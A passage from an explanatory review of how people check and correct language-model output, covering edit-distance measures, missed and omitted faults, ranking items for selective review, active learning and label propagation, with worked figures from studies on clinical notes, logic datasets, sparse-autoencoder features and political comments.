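|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression distance | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.55–0.73 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.55–0.73 |
| TER | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.35–0.56 | 0.26–0.38 |

The compression distance did best when it included the expert's answer, probably because the accountants copied parts of it. It then treats copied sentences as repetition, which is appropriate because pasting takes little time. Without the expert's answer, it was hardly better than Levenshtein distance, and for the translators the two were about equal. A team that already records Levenshtein distances would therefore gain little from switching unless its reviewers often move or paste text.

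Even a correlation of 0.81 accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation in time. For the translators, both distances predicted keystrokes much better than they predicted time, presumably because reading and thinking take time but don't change the text. This limitation matters more for summaries. If a reviewer spends 100 minutes reading all 200 messages and finds the summary correct, the edit distance is zero.

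### What few edits can mean

A reviewer may change little because the draft was good or because they read it carelessly. Suppose one summary contains 10 faults and its reviewer corrects 80% of them, while another contains 20 and its reviewer corrects 40%. Both reviewers make 8 corrections, but the first summary still has 2 faults and the second has 12.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital stays to meet a quality standard. They edited 31.5% of the model-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text. The study concludes that the model's summaries were better. That is plausible, since the reviewers had the same instructions for both, but they may have missed some faults because the prose was fluent, and the edit percentages don't reflect missed faults.

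The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its importance. In the study of chart summaries, a model described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate". The mistake could have led to the wrong treatment, but correcting it takes only five character edits, fewer than many stylistic changes. Many edits do not correct errors. The 30 clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* also changed drafts to reduce legal risk and to meet billing rules.

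A lack of complaints is just as hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues examined 50,123 consultations in which 470 physicians had used an AI scribe. Only 55 of the physicians left written comments, and one physician wrote 151 of the 467 comments. The 415 who left none may have had no problems, or may have corrected the notes without reporting anything.

Asking reviewers about specific faults gives more information. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians assessed 356 notes for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias, and rated the possible harm of each error. These assessments cover only the faults the physicians noticed.

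A project can estimate how many faults its reviewers miss by having two people separately check the same sample of summaries. If the first finds eight faults and the second finds six, including four of those eight, the second has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 12. Together they found ten, so about two remain. The true number missed is likely to be higher, because some faults are hard for everyone to see.

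### Links to evidence and checks of single claims

Highlights can save reviewers time, as citations did for the people checking court filings. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked model answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and decided about 15 seconds faster when the supporting facts were highlighted. But the paper cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

Some tools divide each sentence into separate claims, because a sentence can be partly right. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, give the example of a sentence saying that Hurricane Harvey strengthened quickly over warm water and reached land as a Category 5 storm. The sources confirmed the first claim, but the storm had reached land as a Category 4. A reviewer who checked only the first claim would have approved the sentence.

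Showing reviewers evidence without the machine's verdict can make them more accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online raters checked single sentences from Google's Gemini models. On 280 sentences about which an AI fact-checker was unsure, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% of the time when they saw search results with selected quotations, but not the fact-checker's verdict. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong (61.5% without the evidence, 64.0% with it).

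When raters also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly. But they did worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it had misjudged, so their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped. Showing them everything, including the verdicts and the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

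Explanations may be safer if they stay close to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted relevant passages did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. The researchers warn that selective quotations could still be very persuasive.

A model can give precise page references for false claims. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) asked a model to check a table of facts about ten published studies. The researchers had deliberately made 40 cells wrong by swapping entries between columns and between rows. The model confirmed all 40 as correct and gave page numbers for them. A reviewer who did not open those pages would become more confident in the wrong entries.

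### Finding what a summary leaves out

Links and claim-by-claim checks start from the summary, so they do little to help reviewers find what it leaves out. In one of Xu, Liu and colleagues' examples, a summary of 60 news articles covered business and ignored 26 articles on topics such as dark matter, an omission that could occur even if every sentence were correct and well sourced.

One tool displays the summarized articles on a map. In one version, similar articles lie close together and each summary sentence appears near its sources, so a large group of articles with no sentence nearby suggests an omission. Eighteen people answered ten questions with each of three displays, all of which linked claims to evidence. They got an average of 6.33 right with a plain list of articles and 8.61 with either of two maps. The average time fell from 12.25 minutes with the list to 10.68 with the map that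 grouped similar articles and 8.24 with the map arranged by the order of the summary. The maps helped most with naming the topics in the collection and estimating how many articles covered one. However, some questions suited the maps, such as which article was most relevant to the summary. Each collection also combined two unrelated subjects, and a theme in 5% of similar messages would be harder to see.

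Language models also often fail to detect omissions. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one planted error and had models score both notes in each pair. Eight versions of the model reviewer gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would give 50%. Different wording and voting among several answers did not solve the problem.

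Turning the search for omissions into a series of specific questions helped. The model first lists the facts in the consultation, then checks whether each one is in the note. When it did all of this in one call, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. When it checked each fact separately, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones, and it named the missing fact. Both methods failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

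The same reversal could work for the bank messages. A model could check whether the summary covers the main point of each of the 200 messages, instead of judging whether the summary as a whole is complete. The reviewer would then read only the messages marked as uncovered, where ten complaints about rude staff would be easy to spot.

A summary that passes such a check can still have gaps. Suppose 200 of 1,000 summaries lack something important, and the one-call method performs as it did on the clinical notes. It would flag about 74 of the 200 incomplete summaries and 50 of the 800 complete ones, so about 60% of its flags would be right. Among the 876 summaries without a flag, 126 would still have an omission, so the risk would fall only from 20% to about 14%.

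## Choosing which items a person should check

The model that searched clinical notes for missing facts narrowed down what a person had to read. *Selective review* can do the same for labels and cluster assignments. Software ranks the items by how likely they are to be wrong, and a person checks them from the top until time runs out. How much work this saves and which errors go unchecked depend on the ranking.

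### The effort curve

An *effort curve* plots the accuracy of the whole collection against h, the share of items a person has reviewed. Suppose a share a of the items was right at the start and a perfect reviewer checks them in random order. All the reviewed items are then right, and so is a share a of the others, which gives an accuracy of

h + (1 − h)a = a + (1 − a)h

Accuracy rises in a straight line from its starting value, a, to 1 as the share of items checked, h, rises from 0 to 1. Reaching a target accuracy t requires checking a share h = (t − a)/(1 − a). If 57.5% of the items are right at the start, a person must check 0.325/0.425, or about 76% of them, to reach 90%. If 80% are right at the start, a person must check half.

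Ranking the items changes how quickly review raises accuracy. If the first items in the queue contain a share g of all the errors, reviewing them raises accuracy from a to a + (1 − a)g. In random order, g equals h, the share of items reviewed. The best possible ranking would put every error first. Accuracy would then rise by one percentage point for each 1% of items reviewed, and the collection that started at 57.5% would reach 90% after 32.5% of the items.

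The curve is lower when the reviewer makes mistakes. The next table compares a perfect reviewer with the one from the earlier example, who corrects 54% of the wrong labels and changes 2% of the right ones to wrong ones. Both start with 1,000 labels, 900 of them right.

| Order | Errors among the first 200 | Perfect reviewer, after 200 | Imperfect reviewer, after 200 | Imperfect reviewer, after all 1,000 |
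|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| Fair ranking | 60 | 96.0% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
| Good ranking | 80 | 98.0% | 94.1% | 93.6% |

With the fair ranking, the imperfect reviewer gets most of the benefit of a full review from a fifth of the work. With the good ranking, accuracy peaks and then falls. The last 800 labels are already 97.5% correct, above this reviewer's break-even point of 96.4%, so checking them introduces more errors than it fixes. The reviewer's skill may also vary along the queue. People notice a larger share of errors when errors are common, which helps at the top, but the items there are probably harder.

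### An audit of two logic datasets

FOLIO and MALLS are public datasets for testing how well models translate English into first-order logic formulas. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the reference formulas for 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries. Two reviewers with training in logic each took half and then checked the other's half. They found that 42.5% of the FOLIO formulas and 42% of the MALLS formulas they checked were wrong. One MALLS sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but its formula says that every relaxing vacation includes them.

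GPT-4 wrote the MALLS formulas, and the dataset's creators described the test entries as checked by humans, but that check evidently missed many errors. The FOLIO figure depends partly on how entries are counted, because 73 of the 275 entries are stories of about six sentences, and one wrong sentence makes the whole story count as wrong.

Brunello and colleagues then used the corrected formulas to test selective review. A model receives a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the symbols, and answers "yes" (the formula is right), "no" or "?". If it answers "no" or "?", it also writes a replacement. The reviewer's queue starts with any malformed answers, then "?", "no" and "yes". Averaged over three models and three datasets, the proposed formula was right in 28% of the "?" cases, 51% of the "no" cases and 93% of the "yes" cases.

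A program simulated a perfect reviewer working through this queue by replacing each reviewed formula with the corrected one. With the model Gemma 4 31B, the FOLIO entries reached 90% accuracy after about 20% of the items were reviewed, and the MALLS entries after about 5%.

These savings come from the model both repairing formulas and ordering them. The table separates the two effects for FOLIO, and its last row uses the best prompt.

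| Formulas under review | Order | Right before review | Reviewed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random | 57.5% | 76% |
| Original | Every error first (theoretical) | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| Gemma's new translations | Random | 74% | 61% |
| Original with Gemma's repairs | By verdict | At least 73% | 17% |

Reviewing 17% of the items can add at most 17 points, so Gemma's repairs must have raised accuracy from 57.5% to at least 73% before the simulated reviewer began. Starting from 73%, a reviewer checking items in random order would have to check about 63% of them. Repair therefore reduces the share to check from 76% to 63% or less, and ordering brings it down to 17%. Ordering alone would not have been enough, because even with a perfect ranking of the original formulas, the reviewer would have to check 32.5% of the items.

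On MALLS, accepting all of Gemma's repairs without reviewing any items would have given most of the benefit. Since 90% of the items were right after a person had reviewed 5% of them, at least 85% must have been right after repair alone, compared with 58% of the originals.

Later corrections take more effort. With the best prompt on FOLIO, going from 90% to 95% correct required checking another 18% of the items, only about one in four of which was wrong. The choice of model also matters, and with GPT-4o-mini, reaching 90% on FOLIO required checking 40% to 46% of the items. Sorting by the length of the sentence or formula, on the assumption that long ones are harder, worked much less well than sorting by Gemma's verdicts. Telling Gemma to be suspicious of every formula made its ranking worse, perhaps because this put more correct formulas at the front of the queue.

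A real reviewer would do less well than the simulated one. The two people who made the corrections initially disagreed in 9% of the FOLIO cases about whether the original formula was right. They also marked 51% of the MALLS sentences as ambiguous, but the simulation accepts only one reading of each. Gemma answered "yes" for about half of the items, and more than 97% of those were right, so the imperfect reviewer from the earlier example should leave them alone. The models' repairs can also introduce errors, and they made up to 5% of the formulas wrong in a control set of 213 that were already right.

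### Signals for ranking

The easiest signal to obtain is the labelling model's own confidence. A project can prompt the model for a percentage or use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. For example, if the prompt is whether a label is wrong, and the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "yes" and 0.6 to "no", the estimated chance of an error is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or 33%. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

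A separate program can combine a language model's confidence with other clues. *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method of this kind, in which a trained model called a verifier scores each label using 150 features of the text, the label and the language model's explanation, such as the text's readability. People then relabel the lowest-scoring items. Megagon Labs, which developed the method, reports that the verifier found wrong labels better than a baseline that used only the language model's probabilities.

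The same study tested whether reviewers should see the model's label and explanation. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, people were most accurate when they saw both. On a task about the stance a text takes, neither made a significant difference. Seeing a wrong label, however, made people less accurate. A good ranking fills the review queue with wrongly labeled items, so hiding the labels matters most for these items.

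A second language model can rank the items for checking without any training. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled six datasets of images, tweets and questions about medical scans. Another model, or GPT-4o itself, then estimated the probability that each label was wrong. A different model usually gave the best results, though GPT-4o was nearly as good at checking itself. Asking the checker to reason step by step improved the ranking by up to 22%, but asking the labeller to do so did not consistently improve the labels. Methods based on the probabilities a model assigned to its answers did better than the best of these estimates on only two of the six datasets.

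Lin and colleagues judged the result by training classifiers on the labels. For emotions in tweets, a classifier scored 79.0% when trained on GPT-4o's labels and 81.8% when trained on human ones. It scored 81.4% when human labels replaced GPT-4o's for the 18% of tweets that looked most doubtful and those tweets were given extra weight in training. For irony, the scores were 60.7% with GPT-4o's labels, 70.2% with human labels and 68.5% with the mix, in which 34% of the tweets were reviewed. The corrections came from the dataset's existing labels, not from a new human review. The number of tweets reviewed equalled the number GPT-4o had mislabelled, which a project would not know in advance. A classifier can also perform well despite some wrong labels in its training data, but those labels would still mislead someone reading the collection.

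A strong model can rank items so that most major errors are among the first a person checks. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), three models translated 15,493 passages into English from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Stronger models then scored the translations without seeing a human translation. In a sample of 3,000, the worst-scoring 10% contained 81.6% of the major errors. Models of the same class as the translators were clearly worse at this. Measuring disagreement between the three translations added little, as did translating them back into Pali and comparing the result with the original.

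Other models had classified which errors were major, using a human translation for reference, so the 81.6% may partly reflect agreement between models. The scores were still the best signal on 500 passages that Metzger judged personally. A stronger checker makes less sense for topic labels. Scoring a long translation can take less work than writing one, but checking a topic label requires reading the same text as choosing one. A project that can afford to run the stronger model on every item could have it do the labelling, and would then need another checker.

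Some systems let the checker change labels directly. In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude model label messages from 30 online maths lessons with 11 teaching moves, such as giving a hint. Average kappa was 0.32 without a check, 0.64 when each model reviewed its own labels and 0.44 when another model did. Some pairs of models lowered agreement, probably because the checker applied the definitions more strictly. In Lin and colleagues' study, a different model was usually the best checker, but the checker only set the order of the review queue, so its mistakes wasted a reviewer's time without changing any labels.

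The gain from self-checking may be unusually large here because the first pass in the experiment seems to have gone badly, leaving many errors for a second pass to fix. One person and Gemini each labelled all 1,881 messages to make the reference, and a second person settled their 501 disagreements, siding with Gemini slightly more often than not. Gemini's labels from that stage therefore matched the reference on about 88% of messages, but unchecked labels from the same model agreed with it much less in the experiment.

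Disagreement between two models is another simple signal. The system in *Double Triangle Annotation* accepts a label when two models agree and sends the rest to a person. For 13,595 fields from old French medical directories, such as doctors' names and addresses, this left less than 15% to review. In a test on one page, the first pair of models had error rates of 8.7% and 4.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.087 × 0.044, or 0.4%, of the items. If the errors have a correlation ρ, the share is

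ε₁ε₂ + ρ√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)ε₂(1 − ε₂))

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates. With the correlation of 0.39 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured for other models, this gives 2.6%, about seven times as much. Two models that are both wrong may still give different answers, which would send the item to a person. That is likely for names and addresses, but less so for a short list of topics.

### When people see only the disagreements

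In *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on statements that software had extracted from computer science papers, such as "natural language processing uses word segmentation". The software had its own automatic filters. A language model rechecked the less certain statements, and a person decided only where the model and the filters disagreed. This raised F1 from 77% to 82%, with people checking about 440 of 3,600 statements.

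That experiment also simulated the person. For each statement, the program randomly picked one of the three expert judgements whose majority vote had produced the reference, so the simulated reviewer's answer had already counted towards the correct one. In a second experiment, four doctoral researchers checked statements from a set of 600. The table gives the F1 scores, with ranges for three language models.

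| Who decides | Simulated expert, 3,600 statements | Recruited researchers, 600 statements |
|---|---|---|
| The original software | 77% | 75% |
| A language model, for uncertain statements | 77–80% | 77–79% |
| A person, where model and software disagree | 81–82% | 77–79% |
| A person, for every statement the software accepts | 81% | 56% |

The simulated expert added two to four points to the language model's own result, but the recruited researchers added at most one. Nearly all the improvement in the more realistic test, the one with recruited researchers, therefore came from the second model.

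The last row shows a real effort curve that slopes downwards. When the researchers checked all 300 statements that the software had accepted, precision rose from 73% to 81%, but recall fell from 77% to 42%, because they rejected many statements that the reference counts as correct. Tsaneva and colleagues suggest that the experts who created the reference had more experience. Some statements are also hard to judge, such as "information integration acquires patient address". Checking only the disagreements limited the damage to 61 to 75 statements, whether the researchers or the reference experts were right.

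### Confident errors

All of these signals can miss a wrong label that looks certain. The agent that misread the "cash back" complaint had no reason to mark its label as uncertain, and a second model might well make the same mistake. The label then goes to the bottom of the queue, where no reviewer will see it.

In the simulated knowledge graph experiment, 22% of the accepted statements (roughly 400) were still wrong after the best hybrid review. Reviewers almost certainly never saw most of these errors, because they checked only about 440 statements.

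Suppose a model labels 10,000 bank messages and gets 9,000 right. The ranking flags 2,000 messages, which contain 700 of the 1,000 errors, and a perfect reviewer fixes them all. Accuracy rises to 97%, but 300 errors remain among the 8,000 unflagged messages. The reviewer can't tell from the flagged messages whether 300 errors remain or 30. The 35% error rate among the flagged messages is not a reliable estimate of the error rate in the unflagged messages or in the whole collection.

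The remaining errors may also have a common cause. If 200 of the 300 are complaints about cash machines filed under loyalty rewards, the count for one topic is badly wrong even though overall accuracy is 97%. A reviewer working down from the top of the queue will not discover this until near the bottom.

A random sample of the unflagged messages can reveal it much sooner. If 300 of the 8,000 are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain about four errors on average and has a 98% chance of containing at least one. *Double Triangle Annotation* includes such a check by sending people a random selection of the labels on which the models agreed. Brunello and colleagues advise using a small calibration set to test whether the model's verdicts can be trusted with new data.

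The sample has to be drawn at random from the unflagged messages. Taking the next 100 in the queue would again select those with the lowest model confidence. Hiding the model's labels and mixing the sampled messages with flagged ones also helps keep reviewers from expecting the sampled messages to be labelled correctly.

Checking a sample of labels can miss what the model failed to label. In an example from *LLM_annotate* (2026), a software package for labelling what fictional characters do and what this shows about them, a researcher judged 100 random labels and found 95% fully correct, but this check does not count actions the model overlooked. If a message can have several topics or none, the reviewer should therefore read the whole message and write down every topic that applies.

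Even one high-confidence error can help a reviewer find others like it. A reviewer who finds the "cash back" complaint under loyalty rewards can search that topic for the same phrase and check all the matches, regardless of the model's confidence.

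## Extending a few human judgements to a whole collection

In *propagation*, a person labels a small set of texts, a classifier learns from those labels, and the classifier then labels all the other texts without a person reading each one first. By contrast, a reviewer who finds one misfiled "cash back" complaint and searches for others like it still reads each match before changing its label. BASS propagates labels after its user has labelled about 50 documents.

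If a person labels 200 of 10,000 bank messages perfectly and the classifier is 80% accurate on the others, overall accuracy is 80.4%. The person's labels directly add only 0.4 percentage points, so almost all their value comes from what the classifier learns from them.

Propagation can also work through clusters. In *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008), software arranges the items in a tree of clusters, and a person labels a few members of each cluster. If nearly all of them have the same label, the rest of the cluster gets it too. If the labels are mixed, the software moves to smaller clusters further down the tree. But even when ten random members of a large cluster all have the same label, up to 26% of the cluster could need a different one (at 95% confidence). With 30 matching members, the figure is still about 10%. *Bounded Expectation of Label Assignment*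 (2019) adds that the method gains very little when the clusters don't match the labels. This is likely if, for example, the clusters reflect subject matter and the labels describe emotions.

### Active learning step by step

A project can pick the texts for its small set at random or, like BASS, use active learning, in which the classifier selects them.

1. A person labels a starting set of, say, 30 texts.
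2. The classifier trains on these labels and predicts a label for every other text.
3. The software uses the predictions to choose the next batch, perhaps 50 texts.
4. The person labels the batch, and the classifier trains again on everything labelled so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a stopping rule applies. The classifier then labels the remaining texts.

The most common way to choose a batch is *uncertainty sampling*, which selects the texts whose predicted categories are least certain. With two categories, these are the texts with a predicted probability near 0.5. This resembles ranking items by likely error, but the aim is to improve the classifier, so labelling an uncertain text is useful only if the label helps to classify other texts. Labelling a message that would puzzle any reader does little to improve the classifier.

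Uncertainty sampling can also overlook whole groups of texts. Suppose a bank wants to find all reports of fraud, and its starting set contains reports of stolen cards but none of fake investments. The classifier may wrongly assign messages about investments a very low probability of fraud. Uncertainty sampling then keeps selecting borderline cases such as lost cards, and the reviewer never gets to correct the mistake. *Diversity sampling* reduces this risk by choosing texts that differ from each other. *Query by committee* trains several classifiers and selects the texts that they label differently.

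### Stable predictions can be wrong

Measuring accuracy on a separate labelled set can help decide when to stop labelling, but people have to label that set too. In *A Method for Stopping Active Learning Based on Stabilizing Predictions*, Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker (2014) proposed using 2,000 unlabelled items instead. After each round of labelling, the software calculates Cohen's kappa between the new and previous classifiers' predictions for these items. Labelling stops when the average kappa for the last three pairs of classifiers exceeds 0.99.

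Over 11 tasks, such as spotting spam and recognising names of proteins, this rule stopped after about 2,150 labels on average, and the classifiers had an average F1 of 81.7%. Training on all of the roughly 28,500 available labels gave 81.3%. The rule therefore saved a lot of labelling, but as Bloodgood and Vijay-Shanker acknowledge, it does not measure whether the predictions are correct. It stopped at an F1 of 98% on one spam collection and 61% on newsgroup topics, although the predictions were about equally stable in both cases. More labels would not have helped with the newsgroups, since the full set gave only 55%. A project in that position needs a better classifier or clearer categories.

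Bloodgood and Grothendieck (2015), in *Analysis of Stopping Active Learning based on Stabilizing Predictions*, proved what stability does guarantee. If the kappa between two successive classifiers is above T, their F1 scores against the true labels differ by at most

4(1 − T)/T

For T = 0.99, the bound is about four percentage points. It limits only how much the last round changed the F1, so both classifiers could still be very inaccurate. It also gives little information about rare categories unless the set of unlabelled texts is very large. If each classifier marks about 40 of 2,000 messages as fraud, a single changed prediction lowers kappa to 0.987, below the threshold.

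The choice of unlabelled texts also affects when stability rules stop. *Impact of Stop Sets on Stopping Active Learning for Text Classification* (2022) found that they stop sooner when they use the texts left over from active learning instead of a representative set. This is probably because the person has already labelled many of the doubtful texts, and predictions for the easier ones seldom change. In the fraud example, the predictions for fake investments would be stable from the first round even though they were wrong.

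### DECODE: labelling 16,384 features in two hours

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few *features* out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable pattern, such as mathematical terms or misspelt words.

Because nobody can examine so many features by hand, researchers have language models write the explanations and often score them too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that lets people check the results. Three interpretability researchers used it on 16,384 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had explanations from three language models, and the experts' task was to give every feature one of five labels:

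- *Well explained.* The explanations describe what the texts that activate the feature have in common.
- *Missed syntax.* They overlook a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word.
- *Missed context.* They overlook a shared topic or tone.
- *Noisy activation.* The texts have nothing in common, so no explanation could be right.
- *Incoherent splitting.* Two features divide one concept arbitrarily. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which had a feature of its own.

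The experts first compared pairs of similar features to find arbitrary splits, then judged whether the explanations of the other features were adequate, and finally identified what was wrong with the inadequate ones. At each stage, the tool chose items for the experts to label, starting with typical examples from 20 or 30 clusters, then moving to items near the classifier's decision boundary, and ending with items on which the classifier was confident but two other classifiers outvoted it. A chart showed how many predictions flipped after each round of training. Once few did, the expert could let the classifier label the rest.

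Kim and colleagues measured the results with *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores of the individual categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Expert | Judgements | Minutes | Features given a final label by hand | Macro-F1, hand labels | Macro-F1, propagated labels | Macro-F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 127 | 88 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 167 | 112 | 85 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
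| 3 | 168 | 132 | 106 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The experts' other judgements only moved a feature on to the next stage. A simple rule based on the automatic scores, with no human judgement, reached 0.36, so two hours of an expert's time seems to have barely improved the score. But the rule and the experts' labels made different errors. The rule recognised only 10% of the noisy features and called 58% of them well explained. The experts' labels, including the propagated ones, recognised 67% to 87% of the noisy features but only 55% to 75% of the well-explained ones, compared with 84% for the rule. A researcher who wants to avoid relying on meaningless features would be much better off with the experts' labels.

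The propagated labels were poor partly because the classifiers had little to learn from. Each expert labelled only two or three features as "missed context", and their classifiers gave that label to between 243 and 731 features. For "missed syntax", three hand labels grew to 70 in one session and six grew to 1,187 in another. The classifiers' only inputs were summary numbers, such as the explanation scores and how well the three explanations agreed, and features with different faults can have similar numbers. All three experts found the flip chart useful, and one said that the predictions usually settled as the labelling went on, but stable predictions did not ensure good labels.

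### Why pooling the experts helped

Combining the labels of two experts raised macro-F1 to between 0.50 and 0.54, and combining all three raised it to 0.62. Most of the gain came from higher coverage (the share of test features that somebody had labelled by hand) rather than from voting.

The test set consisted of the 233 features that at least one of the three experts had labelled by hand. Each expert had labelled only 85 to 106 of these, and propagated labels filled the gaps. Pooling the experts' hand labels left no gaps, because every feature in the set had at least one. Replacing propagated labels with a colleague's hand labels changed 259 labels across the three sessions, for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Voting on the features with more than one hand label changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine. The pooled score of 0.62 is therefore essentially the score for hand labels, which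 each expert had already achieved alone. It does not measure label quality on the other 16,151 features, which still have only propagated labels.

The reference labels also have limits. One of the paper's authors and Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled the 233 features without seeing the experts' labels. The author then read the model's reasons and chose the final labels, which took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. The model's reasons may have influenced the author, and Kim and colleagues say the reference reflects one author's interpretation of the categories. Kappa between the experts was only 0.48 to 0.66, so some of their "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements. The two rarest categories together contain only 27 features but determine two-fifths of the macro-F1.

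The tool was also designed to show the experts ambiguous features, so the reference contains too many hard cases. Propagated labels are probably better on ordinary features than 0.23 to 0.29 suggests, but measuring the difference would require a random sample. One expert proposed that the tool offer such a sample for checking.

Kim and colleagues argue that the labels are still good enough to identify the main problem, because noisy activation was the most common fault in all three sessions, at 43% to 46% of features. Totals can be roughly right even when many individual labels are wrong. But the software may partly explain why the sessions agreed. By default, it marked features with low average scores as inadequately explained before anyone looked at them, and the researchers had set the threshold for a low score so that about half the features fell below it.

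### Training on human labels or model labels

A language model can also provide the labels that a classifier learns from. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared training on human labels with training on model labels, using German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. The classifier had to separate hostility towards immigrants from everything else, including criticism of immigration policy.

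A language model first narrowed about 278,000 comments to 25,974 about immigration. Online workers labelled 3,800 of them for training, one worker per comment, and GPT-5.2 labelled them all. The researchers then trained four small language models as classifiers and tested them on comments that at least three people had labelled. The table gives the lowest and highest macro-F1 among the four.

| Training labels | Number | Cost | Macro-F1 |
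|---|---|---|---|
| Human, random comments | 530 | $44 | 67.7–70.2% |
| Human, most uncertain comments | 530 | $44 | 70.3–71.4% |
| Human, all | 3,800 | $316 | 72.5–74.0% |
| GPT-5.2, same comments | 3,800 | $4 | 72.4–76.0% |
| GPT-5.2, all | 24,774 | $28 | 71.8–77.1% |

Three of the four classifiers scored 2.4 to 4.5 points higher when trained on the large set of GPT-5.2 labels than on the human labels, and the fourth scored 2.2 points lower. Labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, gave about the same macro-F1 as human labels.

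The human labels probably cost less than the table shows. Hakimi and colleagues divided the $416 cost of the whole study by the number of comments, but the 1,200 comments they set aside for evaluation had three to six judgements each. Dividing by the number of judgements instead puts the cost of the 3,800 training labels at about $190. That is still almost seven times what GPT-5.2 cost to label more than six times as many comments.

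Active learning made no reliable difference. With human labels, choosing the most uncertain comments beat random choice by 0.2 to 2.6 points after 530 labels. With GPT-5.2's labels, the difference ranged from 1.9 points better to 2.6 points worse. Three other selection methods did no better overall. The first filter had already removed most irrelevant comments, which left less room for selection to improve the results. The finding may therefore not hold for an unfiltered collection.

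The wording of the question mattered more. When asked for a single overall judgement, GPT-5.2 called 30% of the comments hostile. When asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, it called 22% hostile. With the single question, it flagged 29 percentage points more of the comments about welfare and economic competition than people did. With the two-part question, it flagged less than one point more. People also needed the two-part question, because their agreement was very low in a pilot with a single question (Fleiss' kappa of 0.18). Even with the two-part question, GPT-5.2 flagged 49 percentage points more of the comments about border control than people did.

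Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The share of errors made with over 90% confidence was 2% to 14% after training on human labels, 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. A reviewer who checks only low-confidence items would therefore see fewer of the errors. Hakimi and colleagues attribute the higher confidence to model labelling, but the classifiers trained on model labels also had more than six times as much training data, which might have raised their confidence too.

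The study still relied on people to measure these results. They agreed only moderately on the test comments, but a domain expert who relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier labels matched the majority label on 88% of them. A project with a similar task could put most of its human effort into a good test set and leave the training labels to a model.

### Revising the model's instructions

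If a language model labels every text, a person can apply a judgement to the whole collection by adding it to the model's instructions, for example as a rule that sarcastic praise counts as negative. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested whether this brings the labels closer to what people want. Twenty participants, nearly all of them graduate students, wrote instructions for GPT-4o to rate tweets about Covid-19 from extremely negative to extremely positive. They looked at a sample of its labels, revised the instructions and repeated this at least four times. Each participant then labelled 50 tweets by hand as their own reference.

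After four revisions, average accuracy had risen only from 54.2% to 55.3%. Accuracy improved for nine participants, fell for ten and stayed the same for one. Each tweet counts for two percentage points, so some of these changes could come from a single tweet. The participants still gave the tool 6.4 out of 7 for helping them improve their instructions. Neither they nor the people who edited topics in Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment had a reliable way to see whether their changes were working.

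Six of the ten participants who received 50 labelled tweets per round improved, compared with three of the ten who received only ten. Seven of the 12 who worked without the model's explanations improved, compared with two of the eight who saw them. In both comparisons, though, the less successful group had started with higher accuracy by chance, so part of its decline may be regression to the mean. People who saw explanations also agreed more with each other when labelling the final tweets (kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.19), which suggests that the explanations led them to label more like the model.

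Software that automatically searches for better instructions did not help consistently either, probably because participants gave it only about 11 labelled examples on average. He et al. recommend labelling 50 to 100 texts before starting. The tool can then hide these labels and show only the accuracy, so that people can still change their minds about the categories.

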